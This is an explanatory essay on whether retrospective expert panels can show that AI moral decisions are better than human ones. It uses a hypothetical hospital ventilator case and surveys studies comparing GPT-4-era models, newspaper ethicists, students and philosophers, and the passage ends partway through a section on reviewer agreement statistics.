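# Judging whether AI moral decisions are better than human ones through retrospective expert review

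## What the review is and what it is meant to show

In retrospective expert review, qualified people judge a decision after it has been made. Hospitals review deaths this way, and appeal courts review judgments. Since 2000, several writers have proposed closely related procedures for machines, in which competent people compare a machine's decisions with human ones and say which they think are better.

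Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. The first, a man of 70, arrived two hours earlier and will probably live if he gets it. The second, a woman of 35, has a somewhat lower chance of surviving with it but many more years ahead of her if she does. An AI system the hospital consults recommends giving it to the woman. The hospital's triage committee, which has the final say on who gets scarce equipment, gives it to the man. Six months later, a panel of three intensive-care doctors, a nurse and a clinical ethicist reads the file, and four of the five conclude that the AI had the better answer.

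The AI and the committee each reached a verdict on what to do in the case and gave a justification, meaning the reasons for that verdict. Their verdicts differ, which makes this a discordant case. The panel's statement is an endorsement. A panel can endorse a verdict as acceptable, as right, or as better than an alternative, and here it did only the last.

The hospital might want to conclude that the AI was right about these two patients, or that the AI judges such cases better than the committee and should decide them from now on. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November 2026 that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and others think it becomes irrational to refuse AI control once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person. According to Castro (2026), in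 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei rejected that account of his views the same day and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. On either view, it matters a good deal what counts as demonstrating that AI does better. Survival rates can show that a treatment works, but it is much less clear what a demonstration would consist of for a moral decision. Approval by a panel is one candidate.

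### The steps of the review

Someone first has to choose the cases. The hospital could send the panel every allocation decision from the past year, a random sample, or only the decisions that led to a complaint. Including many easy cases on which the AI and the committee agreed will raise the AI's approval rate, but it won't help show which of the two is better, because an endorsement in those cases counts equally for both.

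Panel members work from a file, without having been on the ward. The file holds test results, survival estimates, times of arrival and the two justifications. Whoever compiled it had to decide what was relevant, and the panel cannot consider facts that nobody wrote down. If the file is complete and tidy, the panel also cannot assess whether a decision-maker would notice that an important fact was missing and ask for it before deciding.

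Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, raise a related objection to tests of machine morality that rely on conversation or on written descriptions of actions. Someone can correctly say that helping others is good and never help anyone. How much this weakens the review depends on what the AI does. In the ventilator case it only gave advice, so the file contains nearly everything there is to judge. If the AI could reassign beds or order drugs itself, the file would leave out more of its conduct.

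The organiser also appoints the panel and decides whether to tell its members which verdict came from the AI, what happened to the patients, and what the justifications for the verdicts were. The AI's verdict is hard to conceal because the later notes show which of the two verdicts the hospital carried out. If members learn what happened to the patients, hindsight bias (overestimating how predictable an outcome was) and outcome bias (rating a decision by how it turned out) can both affect their answers.

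The result depends heavily on what the members are asked. All five might find both the AI's choice of the woman and the committee's choice of the man acceptable, while four of them still prefer the woman. These answers are consistent, but a hospital could report only the first and claim unanimous endorsement of its AI, or report only the second and claim the same for its committee.

The next step is to count the votes within each case and the results across cases. An approval rate of 80 per cent may mean that four of the five panel members approved every verdict, or that all five approved four out of every five verdicts. In the first situation, one member dissents throughout, perhaps over a principle, while in the second the whole panel agrees that the AI got a fifth of the cases wrong. Finally, someone draws a claim from the count.

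### Three claims that approval might support

The weakest claim is that the verdict was acceptable, meaning that a reasonable, informed decision-maker could have reached it. Opposite verdicts can both be acceptable in this sense. This claim is enough for many practical purposes, such as checking whether a hospital's AI gives outrageous advice.

Calling the verdict right means that the woman should have had the ventilator and that the committee made a mistake. This assumes that the case has a right answer. Some panel members may doubt that it does, but they can still vote for one of the patients if the form requires a choice.

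The claim that the AI judges better than people is different because it concerns a rate over many decisions. Here, superhuman moral judgment means reaching right or better-supported verdicts more often than a specified human comparison group. No single case can establish that rate, however convincing the panel finds the AI's answer. The AI also does not have to be reliable in absolute terms. An AI that is right in 70 cases out of 100 outperforms a committee that is right in 60, but it still gives 30 wrong verdicts.

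Accumulating evidence for the first of these claims does not amount to evidence for the last. If a panel has found an AI's verdicts acceptable 1,000 times in a row, but the committee would have had the same record, the result is no evidence that the AI's decisions are better than the committee's.

### Two earlier proposals

The use of outside judges to compare machine and human moral decisions goes back to a 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser. They started from Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Their Moral Turing Test restricts the conversation to morality. They also described a variant without conversation, in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with all identifying details removed, and tries to pick out the machine.

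A machine could fail either version because its answers were noticeably better than a person's, a flaw that Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Allen, Varner and Zinser had already seen this problem and proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says which of the two responses or actions is more moral instead of trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if it is judged at least as moral as the human. Almost 25 years later, Aharoni and colleagues knew of no systematic trial of either test before their own.

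"Equal or better" is a test of parity, which falls short of superhuman judgment. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) argue in *Issues in robot ethics* that a machine that merely resembles people may be as fallible as they are, and that it is reasonable to demand more of a robot than of a human. They describe the aim of the comparative test as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. Taken literally, that is stricter than a claim of superiority needs to be. An AI that did better than the committee in 90 cases and worse in 10 would not qualify, although most people would call it the better judge unless the 10 were disasters.

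The other proposal comes from law. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed a test for when a legal system should accept a machine as a translator, a writer of briefs or a judge. He called it the Modified John Henry Test, after the steel-driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers in the field all carry out the same ten tasks. When there is no objective way to measure the results, a panel of about ten experts evaluates all the work without knowing which is the computer's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. With these numbers, the panel has 110 pieces of work to evaluate, which means 1,100 assessments if every expert assesses every piece.

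Volokh leaves open whether the panel should decide by a majority or, for more caution, a supermajority. He adds that a machine's mistakes should be no more frequent and no more serious than human ones, since an interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more harm than one who picks a clumsy word. For judges, he proposes that the panel decide by how persuasive the written opinion is.

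The hospital's review differs from this competition in ways that mostly weaken it. Its panel compares the AI's verdict with one human verdict, where Volokh's would have ten, so a win for the AI might only mean that this committee judged worse than usual. A fairly simple but laborious fix would be for the hospital to send the file, as it stood on the night of the decision, to triage committees elsewhere. The panel would then receive their verdicts along with the original two, all with no names attached.

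Volokh's more basic commitment is to judging a system by its output. If it reliably yields opinions that people regard as sound, he sees no reason to insist that it reach them in any particular way. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, take nearly the opposite view. They consider tests of this kind insufficient for an ethical evaluation. They would rather design a transparent system that represents its decisions explicitly in terms of norms, and then verify the system itself. Where engineers can build such a system, verification has the advantage that it can cover cases no panel has seen. The review is of most interest for systems that have no explicit norms to inspect.

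### Better than whom

Volokh calls his pass mark the Ordinary Schlub Criterion. The machine has to match the average person it would replace, not the best. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railroad could not hire a whole team of men like him. The average depends on the relevant pool, so a company that employs first-rate translators should compare the software with first-rate translators, and a machine proposed for the Supreme Court should be compared with experienced appellate judges, not with the typical applicant for a state trial court.

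For the ventilator, "better than people" could mean better than an average member of the public, a working triage committee, or the most respected clinical ethicists in the country, which are very different achievements. Published comparisons have also used different groups. The human texts in the study by Aharoni and colleagues came from undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the ethics column of *The New York Times*. How a model compares with undergraduates is little evidence of how it compares with an expert like Appiah.

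The hospital needs the middle comparison, because the AI would replace the committee. Calling an AI's moral judgment superhuman without qualification requires the hardest comparison. Choosing a panel for that one is awkward, because the most respected ethicists would be both the comparison group and the natural choice of judges.

### Why a panel and not a measurement

Some fields do not need an expert panel to judge whether a machine decides better than a human. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes the robot umpire, a radar system that calls balls and strikes in baseball. The top tier of the minor leagues was using it when he wrote. Human umpires get about 8 per cent of these calls wrong. Even people who dislike the robot concede that it is more accurate, and Major League Baseball has used the technology to grade its human umpires.

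Hasday explains this consensus with a small formula. He first sorts pitches, and likewise court cases, into four categories. Some are determinate: everyone who reviewed all the evidence would agree. The rest are indeterminate because the rule is unclear, because the facts are unclear, or for both reasons. Out of 100 pitches or cases, let *A* be the number that are determinate and *B* the number that are not. Let *C* be the share of determinate ones that humans get wrong and *D* the share that the machine gets wrong. A consensus that the machine is more accurate can form if

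*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*.

The left side of the formula is the number of clear mistakes that the machine avoids. The right side is the number of cases people could still argue about, and the formula assumes that the machine does worse than the human in all of them. Hasday's example has 95 determinate pitches, 5 indeterminate ones, a human error rate of 8 per cent and a machine that never errs. The machine avoids 7.6 mistakes, which is more than 5, so it does better overall even if it does worse on every indeterminate pitch.

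This condition is hard to meet. Since *A* and *B* add up to 100, an 8-point advantage is enough only if at least 93 in 100 cases are determinate. If half or fewer are determinate, no advantage is enough, even if the machine gets every determinate case right and humans get every one wrong.

Hasday doubts that courts will often meet it, because clear disputes tend not to reach a judge, judges differ in philosophy far more than umpires differ over the strike zone, and most of the facts were not recorded when they happened. The hospital is in much the same position. If one patient could not benefit from the ventilator at all, the case would be determinate, but the committee would hardly be needed. The case of the man and the woman is indeterminate both because doctors may disagree about the survival estimates and because ethicists may disagree about whether years of future life should count.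 A review limited to discordant cases will probably contain a high proportion of indeterminate ones.

Even in baseball, where radar can locate a pitch to within a fraction of an inch, people had to agree on what a strike was. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space, but human umpires usually call a ball when a pitch only clips the bottom of its front or the top of its back. Players and fans expect that call, so the league changed the robot's zone to a two-dimensional one.

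Among other options for courts, Hasday suggests a substitute for the radar, which is to score robot and human judges by how often their decisions match those of the human judges who decide the appeals. In the ventilator case, the expert panel likewise supplies the reference standard, the judgment treated as correct when others are scored against it. Engineers can check a radar against the known position of a ball, but the hospital has no comparable way to check its panel, and any error the panel makes becomes an error in the AI's score.

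## What comparisons of AI and human moral advice have found

Since 2023, several research groups have run comparisons similar to the hospital's. They showed people a moral problem with one answer from a language model and one from a human, usually without saying which was which, and asked how good each answer was. Most of the judges were members of the public, and most of the models are now several generations old.

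### GPT-4 against a newspaper ethicist

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, published between May and August 2023. One reader asked how to share two Taylor Swift tickets among four fans. Another received $25,000 a month from a trust fund he had hidden from his spouse of ten years, and wondered whether to confess. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for one answer to each dilemma. To keep raters from recognising the machine's style, they gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and adjusted their instructions until the length and layout matched his. They used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, before the columns appeared, so Appiah's replies cannot have been in its training data.

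The raters were 100 paid survey-takers from Prolific, 90 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some saw one answer at a time and rated from 1 to 7 how useful it would be to the person with the problem. Others saw both answers and had to pick the more useful one. Nobody told the raters that a machine had written any of the advice, though many of the students and experts had guessed it by the end. The AI and human answers had nearly equal average scores in all three groups, and only the Prolific group showed a clear preference when raters had to choose.

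| Raters | Appiah, mean score | GPT-4, mean score | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The experts' results are the most relevant to expert review, but they are also the weakest evidence in the table, because about a dozen people made all 110 choices. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reanalysed the same data and put the odds of an expert choosing GPT-4 at 1.23 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.00. The data are therefore consistent with experts preferring GPT-4 anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the time. The scores are more informative when the three groups are pooled. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, with an interval from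 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher, so a large advantage for Appiah is unlikely on this measure.

The 2026 paper does not test current models. Its expert ratings come from the autumn of 2023, and its new experiment, on the effect of naming the source, also used GPT-4.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They used 501 raters to compare models' moral explanations with those of ordinary Americans, and 900 to compare GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's. According to Meincke and colleagues, raters thought the model better on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness, and it kept its advantage when compared with Appiah. Meincke and colleagues also note that GPT-4o's training data included material from the period from which Dillion and colleagues drew their columns, so the model may have seen some of Appiah's answers. Ratings of correctness are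 closer to what the hospital wants to know than ratings of usefulness, but the raters had no particular training in ethics.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

Aharoni and colleagues recruited 299 US adults, representative of the country by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a philosophy undergraduate had written the other. The researchers picked the best student passages from a class of 68 but took the first answer GPT-4 gave, which if anything favoured the students. Participants compared the passages on ten qualities before the researchers mentioned a computer, and only seven guessed that a computer had written some of the passages.

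Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and agreed with them more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The effect size was large by the usual conventions (*r* = −0.64) because so many participants favoured GPT-4, although few did so by a wide margin. On a scale from −10 (the computer's passage preferred in all ten pairs) to +10 (the student's preferred in all ten), the median overall score was −1.4, so a typical participant favoured GPT-4 in only one or two more pairs than the student.

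One of the acts was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both called it wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentioned the threat to the man's life and his right to safety and autonomy. Because the verdicts were the same, any preference among raters had to come from the explanation or the style. This was not a discordant case in the hospital's terms, and a preference for GPT-4's passage is not evidence that it would make better decisions than the student.

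The newspaper studies have the same problem, though less severely. Terwiesch and Meincke did not examine whether Appiah and GPT-4 had recommended different things, and they acknowledge that "useful" may have meant "actionable" to one rater and "compassionate" to another. Meincke and colleagues add that their raters judged the substance of the advice and the writing together. All these studies measured the perceived quality of a text, which can be high even when the text recommends the wrong thing.

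Terwiesch and Meincke also acknowledge that averaging the scores can penalize controversial advice, which they suggest is sometimes the most valuable kind. Advice that half the raters score 7 and the other half score 1 averages 4, and loses to advice that everyone scores 5. A moral adviser with much better judgment than its raters would presumably give some answers they dislike, and those answers would lower its average.

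### Hiding the source

After the ratings, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to find it. About 80 per cent got more than half the pairs right. Participants most often mentioned differences in word choice and length. Taking the names off a file may therefore not be enough to blind a panel. The hospital could have someone rewrite both justifications in the same plain style, or have the AI imitate the human, as Terwiesch and Meincke did.

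In the new experiment by Meincke and colleagues, participants preferred GPT-4's advice less often when they knew its source. Each of the 642 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw five of the 20 dilemmas in one of three randomly assigned conditions. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time. People who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled preferred GPT-4's in 46.8 per cent of cases, and people who read the same advice without labels preferred it in 53.7 per cent.

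The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is hard to interpret, because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to which advice was more useful. The gap between 46.8 and 53.7 per cent can be attributed to the labels, since nothing else differed. This effect of about seven percentage points is modest, but it was enough to change which advice was preferred. A hospital that told its panel which verdict came from the AI could get the opposite result from one that did not, even with the same cases and text.

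Participants scored Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale when they saw the labels, but there was no significant difference without them. Because the labels identified both sources, some participants may have been deferring to a human expert rather than showing a dislike of machines.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, looked at verdicts and justifications separately. Qian works at Google DeepMind. The researchers put 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, each of which answered every scenario 30 times. Every answer was a yes or no with a reason. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers and said whether a human or an AI had written each one, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. These raters knew from the start that the answers came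 from both sources and earned five cents for each answer whose source they identified correctly.

Raters preferred the human justifications on non-moral questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, and the models' justifications in the most disturbing dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Across all kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. The pattern held when the researchers disguised one model's answers by shortening them and adding typos.

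This does not prove that the belief caused the disagreement, because a rater who finds an answer repellent may conclude for that reason that no human wrote it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random, and their result makes it more likely that at least part of the pattern is a real bias. Neither experiment tested how experts react to the label.

The case for hiding who wrote each text from the panel is stronger than the case for revealing it, at least until the panel has voted. A careful paragraph from a human is some evidence that the writer thought about the patients. It is weaker evidence from a system that can write one for either patient on request. A reviewer who knows the source can allow for that, but a reviewer who doesn't know it can still make the same allowance for both texts.

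### A choice with no answer key

In some studies, researchers ask a model to make a choice instead of giving advice. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes one such study, led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State, which is similar to the ventilator case. The researchers asked several AI chatbots which of two patients should get a kidney, describing the patients by traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. Hundreds of people, not described as having medical training, had already made the same choices in earlier studies. The patients differed in one trait in some comparisons and in several in others, and in some the chatbot could also choose to flip a coin.

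The chatbots tended to focus on one factor, such as drinking, while people weighed several. They also almost never chose the coin flip, though people often expressed indecision. The researchers regard these tendencies as oversimplification and unwarranted confidence.

The study clearly shows that the chatbots and people chose differently. Whether the chatbots chose worse is a moral question that the human answers cannot settle. Someone who thinks a patient's children should have no bearing on who gets an organ will not think people chose better by considering them. Hosseini suggests that people may choose to flip a coin because they do not want to accept agency, which is hardly a sign of better judgment. But if two patients have equal claims, a coin flip is arguably the only fair way to choose between them, and a system that always picks a patient makes the same mistake in every such case.

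Agreement with the human majority is a particularly poor test of superhuman moral judgment, because an AI that improved on the majority's view would have to depart from it somewhere, and the test would count each departure as an error. The options on the hospital's form also matter, because a panel member who thinks the hospital should have drawn lots cannot say so if the form offers only the man and the woman.

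### Grading the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that researchers should mostly stop looking for an answer key. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' ethical competence. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared model answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers or experts. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning. The smallest set of cases was the eight medical ethics vignettes that Balas and colleagues (2024) used to have an expert panel evaluate GPT-4. That set is also the most similar to the hospital's review.

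Their argument starts from the claim that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. To get an answer key from judges who disagree, someone has to combine their answers. Different ways of combining them give different keys, and the result can be incoherent. Suppose three of the hospital's reviewers agree that the woman should get the ventilator only if future years of life should count and her chance of survival is high enough. The nurse accepts both conditions and votes for the woman. The ethicist accepts only that future years count, one of the doctors accepts only that her chance is high enough, and both vote for the man. Each condition therefore has majority support, but the majority votes against giving her the ventilator.

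Snoswell and colleagues would therefore ask a model to be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society ask of one another. They list four requirements: its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should justify them with adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable. People can predict and cooperate with such a system even when they disagree with it. The justification must also be the real basis for the verdict, which none of the 69 papers had checked.

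This standard fits the modest claim that an AI's verdict was acceptable. It fits the claim that it was better than a human one less well, because the AI and the triage committee could both meet all four requirements and still give the ventilator to different patients. Researchers could still compare the two by counting failures. They could give the AI and the committee 100 pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's surname, and record how often each changes its verdict. Fewer changes would be evidence of better-supported verdicts, whichever patient ought to have had the ventilator. This evidence would not be sufficient, because a rule that always favoured the patient with the lower bed number would also pass the test with no changes.

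*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) grades moral reasoning against criteria written by experts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and another expert reviewed each scenario's list. A criterion might require a response to identify a particular consideration, weigh it against another, or avoid harmful advice. Each has a weight between −3 (critically detrimental) and +3 (critically important). A language model then checks whether a response meets each criterion. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones should get 100, and one that does the reverse should get 0.

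The researchers checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote a good analysis arguing for one action, and another group wrote one arguing for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. When the reasoning is graded, a good argument for the man should receive about the same mark as a good argument for the woman.

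They also tested the automated judge against human experts. Two experts marked responses to 100 scenarios by hand and agreed with each other fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge the researchers adopted scored 76 out of 100 in its worst category on F1, which measures how well its decisions match the human ones. That is usable for averages over thousands of criteria, but it leaves considerable room for error in any single case.

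Chiu and colleagues concluded that the leading models of 2025 were still lacking in moral reasoning. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. The models also tended to favour particular moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce, and Kant's ethics of duty.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute that conclusion. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*. Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 500 public scenarios, and found a mean of 70.9 out of 100. They attribute much of the shortfall to the criteria. Many combine several demands or require a point to be made in one particular way, although experts are supposed to keep each criterion general under the benchmark's own instructions.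 They had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The revisions altered 44 per cent of all the criteria, and the mean rose to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar also gave models the experts' task of listing criteria. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the experts' lists. In a comparison of 11 models on another 100 cases, points raised only by the models outnumbered points raised only by the experts by 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' additional points were about framing the problem fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers would not call these moral considerations.

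Scores on the rewritten benchmark differ little between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. It is equally plausible that the criteria became so general that any competent essay satisfies them. AI models did the rewriting, checking and scoring, so the results would not reveal a blind spot that they share.

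Neither set of scores shows how the models compare with people. Zhu and Lazar note that without humans doing the same analysis, a mark of 60 in the original scores could be below, at or above the human level. The experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are a poor substitute for that comparison because they come from only 30 cases and from texts of about 500 words. Chiu and colleagues warn that longer answers tend to score higher on such benchmarks because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

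*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) sets out what a good test would have to establish and does not rank any models. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose the hospital's AI chose the woman because her notes came second in the file. Its answer and justification might look exactly as they do now, so the panel could not detect this. Someone with access to the AI could check by swapping the order of the notes.

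Haas and colleagues call for a range of such tests, some designed to make a model fail and others to confirm that it responds to the right features. Their reason is that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", according to the paper as quoted by UAB, one author's university. An approval record covers only the cases in it, but the hospital wants to know how the model will perform with next year's patients.

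### Untidy cases and actual conduct

Nearly all the studies so far used cases that someone had already written up to make the problem clear, as a newspaper column does for its readers and the hospital's file does in much the same way for its panel. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps the models. They began with 12 published vignettes and collected answers from six models and from members of the public. Then 590 lay raters compared the answers in pairs on five points: finding the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what information was missing.

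The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength *β*, with the human answers set at 0 here, and the probability that a competitor beats the human answer is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>).

GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 for finding the relevant features, which means it would win about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five points. The human answers were better than average because the researchers had selected the best of several for each vignette.

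They then wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. When 586 new raters judged the responses, the models' advantage disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a strength of −0.35 at finding the relevant features, so it would beat the public only about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model also did significantly worse than the public, and the other three models did about as well. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may well have closed the gap.

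Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and the raters judged their answers no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday problems like these, or they may have one that lay raters don't recognise. The hospital assumes the second explanation is at least partly true when it chooses an expert panel.

A model that finds the right considerations in a messy case may still not act on them. Snoswell and colleagues treat understanding moral reasons and acting on them as separate abilities, and they judge that language models are far better at understanding. They read recent work as showing that how well a model understands moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly.

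## Who sits on the panel and how reliable it is

The hospital chose doctors, a nurse and an ethicist for its panel because they seemed likely to judge such cases well. On moral questions, it is hard to get evidence that they do.

### The credentials problem

Anyone can check an astronomer who predicts an eclipse by looking up at the stated time, without understanding the calculation. Nothing similar settles whether an ethicist was right to say that the woman should have had the ventilator. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the credentials problem. As an argument, it runs:

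1. People who are not moral experts can identify one only if they can tell whose moral verdicts are right more often.
2. To tell this, they need an independent check on those verdicts, one that is not itself a matter of serious controversy.
3. Hard moral questions have no such check.
4. Non-experts therefore cannot identify moral experts on hard questions.

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who made the point about the missing check on moral expertise in 2008. Lackey adds that people who disagree widely about a subject often also disagree about who the experts are. The argument leaves open whether moral experts exist, but if nobody can recognise them, a hospital has no way to choose them for a panel. If the hospital relies on its own moral opinions instead, it will tend to appoint people who share them.

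Requiring an independent check may be too strict. Nobody has one for their own moral judgments either, and most people still trust their own judgment to some degree. Several partial checks also exist.

One qualification for the panel is knowing the relevant facts. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) points out that moral expertise can be limited to one domain, such as the ethics of war, and that ignorance of the relevant facts can disqualify someone. An expert on end-of-life ethics needs to know at least roughly which treatments prolong life. The hospital can check whether a doctor's survival estimates were accurate, much as it could check an astronomer's predictions.

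*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* distinguishes pure moral deference from deference to someone with better information or a clearer head. A man who asks a friend in the non-profit sector which charity saves the most lives per dollar is relying on her for a fact. A teacher who asks a colleague to suggest a grade for a disruptive student, because he fears his irritation will affect the mark, is relying on a clearer head. Neither seems odd, but it does seem odd to slap someone and offer as one's only defence that a friend said it was permissible. According to the paper, this is because the person who does so is deferring to an equal.

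The hospital's panel can probably think more clearly than a committee that had to decide that night, and its doctors may know more about survival. But if the panel and the committee disagree only about whether years of future life should count, on this account they are equals, and the panel's support for the AI carries much less weight.

Knowledge of the arguments is another partial check. Alvin Goldman, whom Lackey quotes, distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary questions, which concern the evidence and arguments and what leading figures make of them. Lackey notes that there is no consensus on whether abortion is wrong, but most people accept that the woman's rights and the status of the fetus are central issues. A hospital could test candidates on this kind of knowledge. Those who pass should be good at spotting considerations the committee missed, but they may be no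 better at reaching the right verdict, since ethicists who know the same arguments often reach opposite conclusions.

Physicists disagree about fundamentals too. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that physics has no experts. Cholbi, who takes this comparison from Dien Ho, answers that rival physical theories can agree about what people will observe. The closest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a particular case, and people consult a moral expert because they are unsure of that judgment.

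Cholbi himself holds that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory, which makes the hospital's task even harder. If utilitarianism is correct, a Kantian on the panel is not an expert, so the hospital would have to settle the dispute between the two theories before it could say which members are experts.

The hospital could test candidates on easy cases and reject anyone who would give the ventilator to whichever family paid most. But Cholbi thinks knowledge of straightforward morality is widespread, so passing such a test would not distinguish an expert from most other adults. The hospital could also look at how people fare after taking a candidate's advice. If their marriages and friendships keep improving, that is some evidence the advice is good. This method works badly for ventilator decisions, because one patient's gain is the other's loss and nobody sees how the alternative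 would have turned out.

### Whether training in ethics makes judgment steadier

The hospital can test reviewers for consistency without knowing the right answers, just as it can test the AI and the committee. A reviewer fails if they favour whichever patient the file describes first.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman applied this test to philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave hypothetical cases in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers, several hundred other academics and more than a thousand people outside academia. In one pair of cases, participants judged whether someone may save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path, and whether someone may save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected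 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that time to think did not make philosophers' judgments less biased. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. They used the trolley problem again, along with a choice between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Saving 200 of the 600 is the same as letting 400 die, but people choose differently depending on the wording. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics to the wording and order of the cases, and those who reported expertise on the issues in question did no better.

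Later findings are slightly more favorable to the experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but the ethicists had a slight advantage in some cases.

Ethicists could be swayed by the order of the cases and still be right more often than other people. The experiments mainly remove one reason for preferring ethicists, which is the expectation that they resist such effects. The experiments also used short hypothetical cases, and an ethicist who has spent years on real hospital files may be more consistent on those. Either way, the hospital can easily limit the influence of order and wording by showing half the panel the AI's verdict first and the other half the committee's, and by giving every survival estimate both as a chance of living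 and as a chance of dying.

### How often reviewers agree

Two reviewers who contradict each other cannot both be right, so low agreement limits how good the members of a panel can be. Raw percentages flatter them, because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of yeses and noes but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 0 when the reviewers agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

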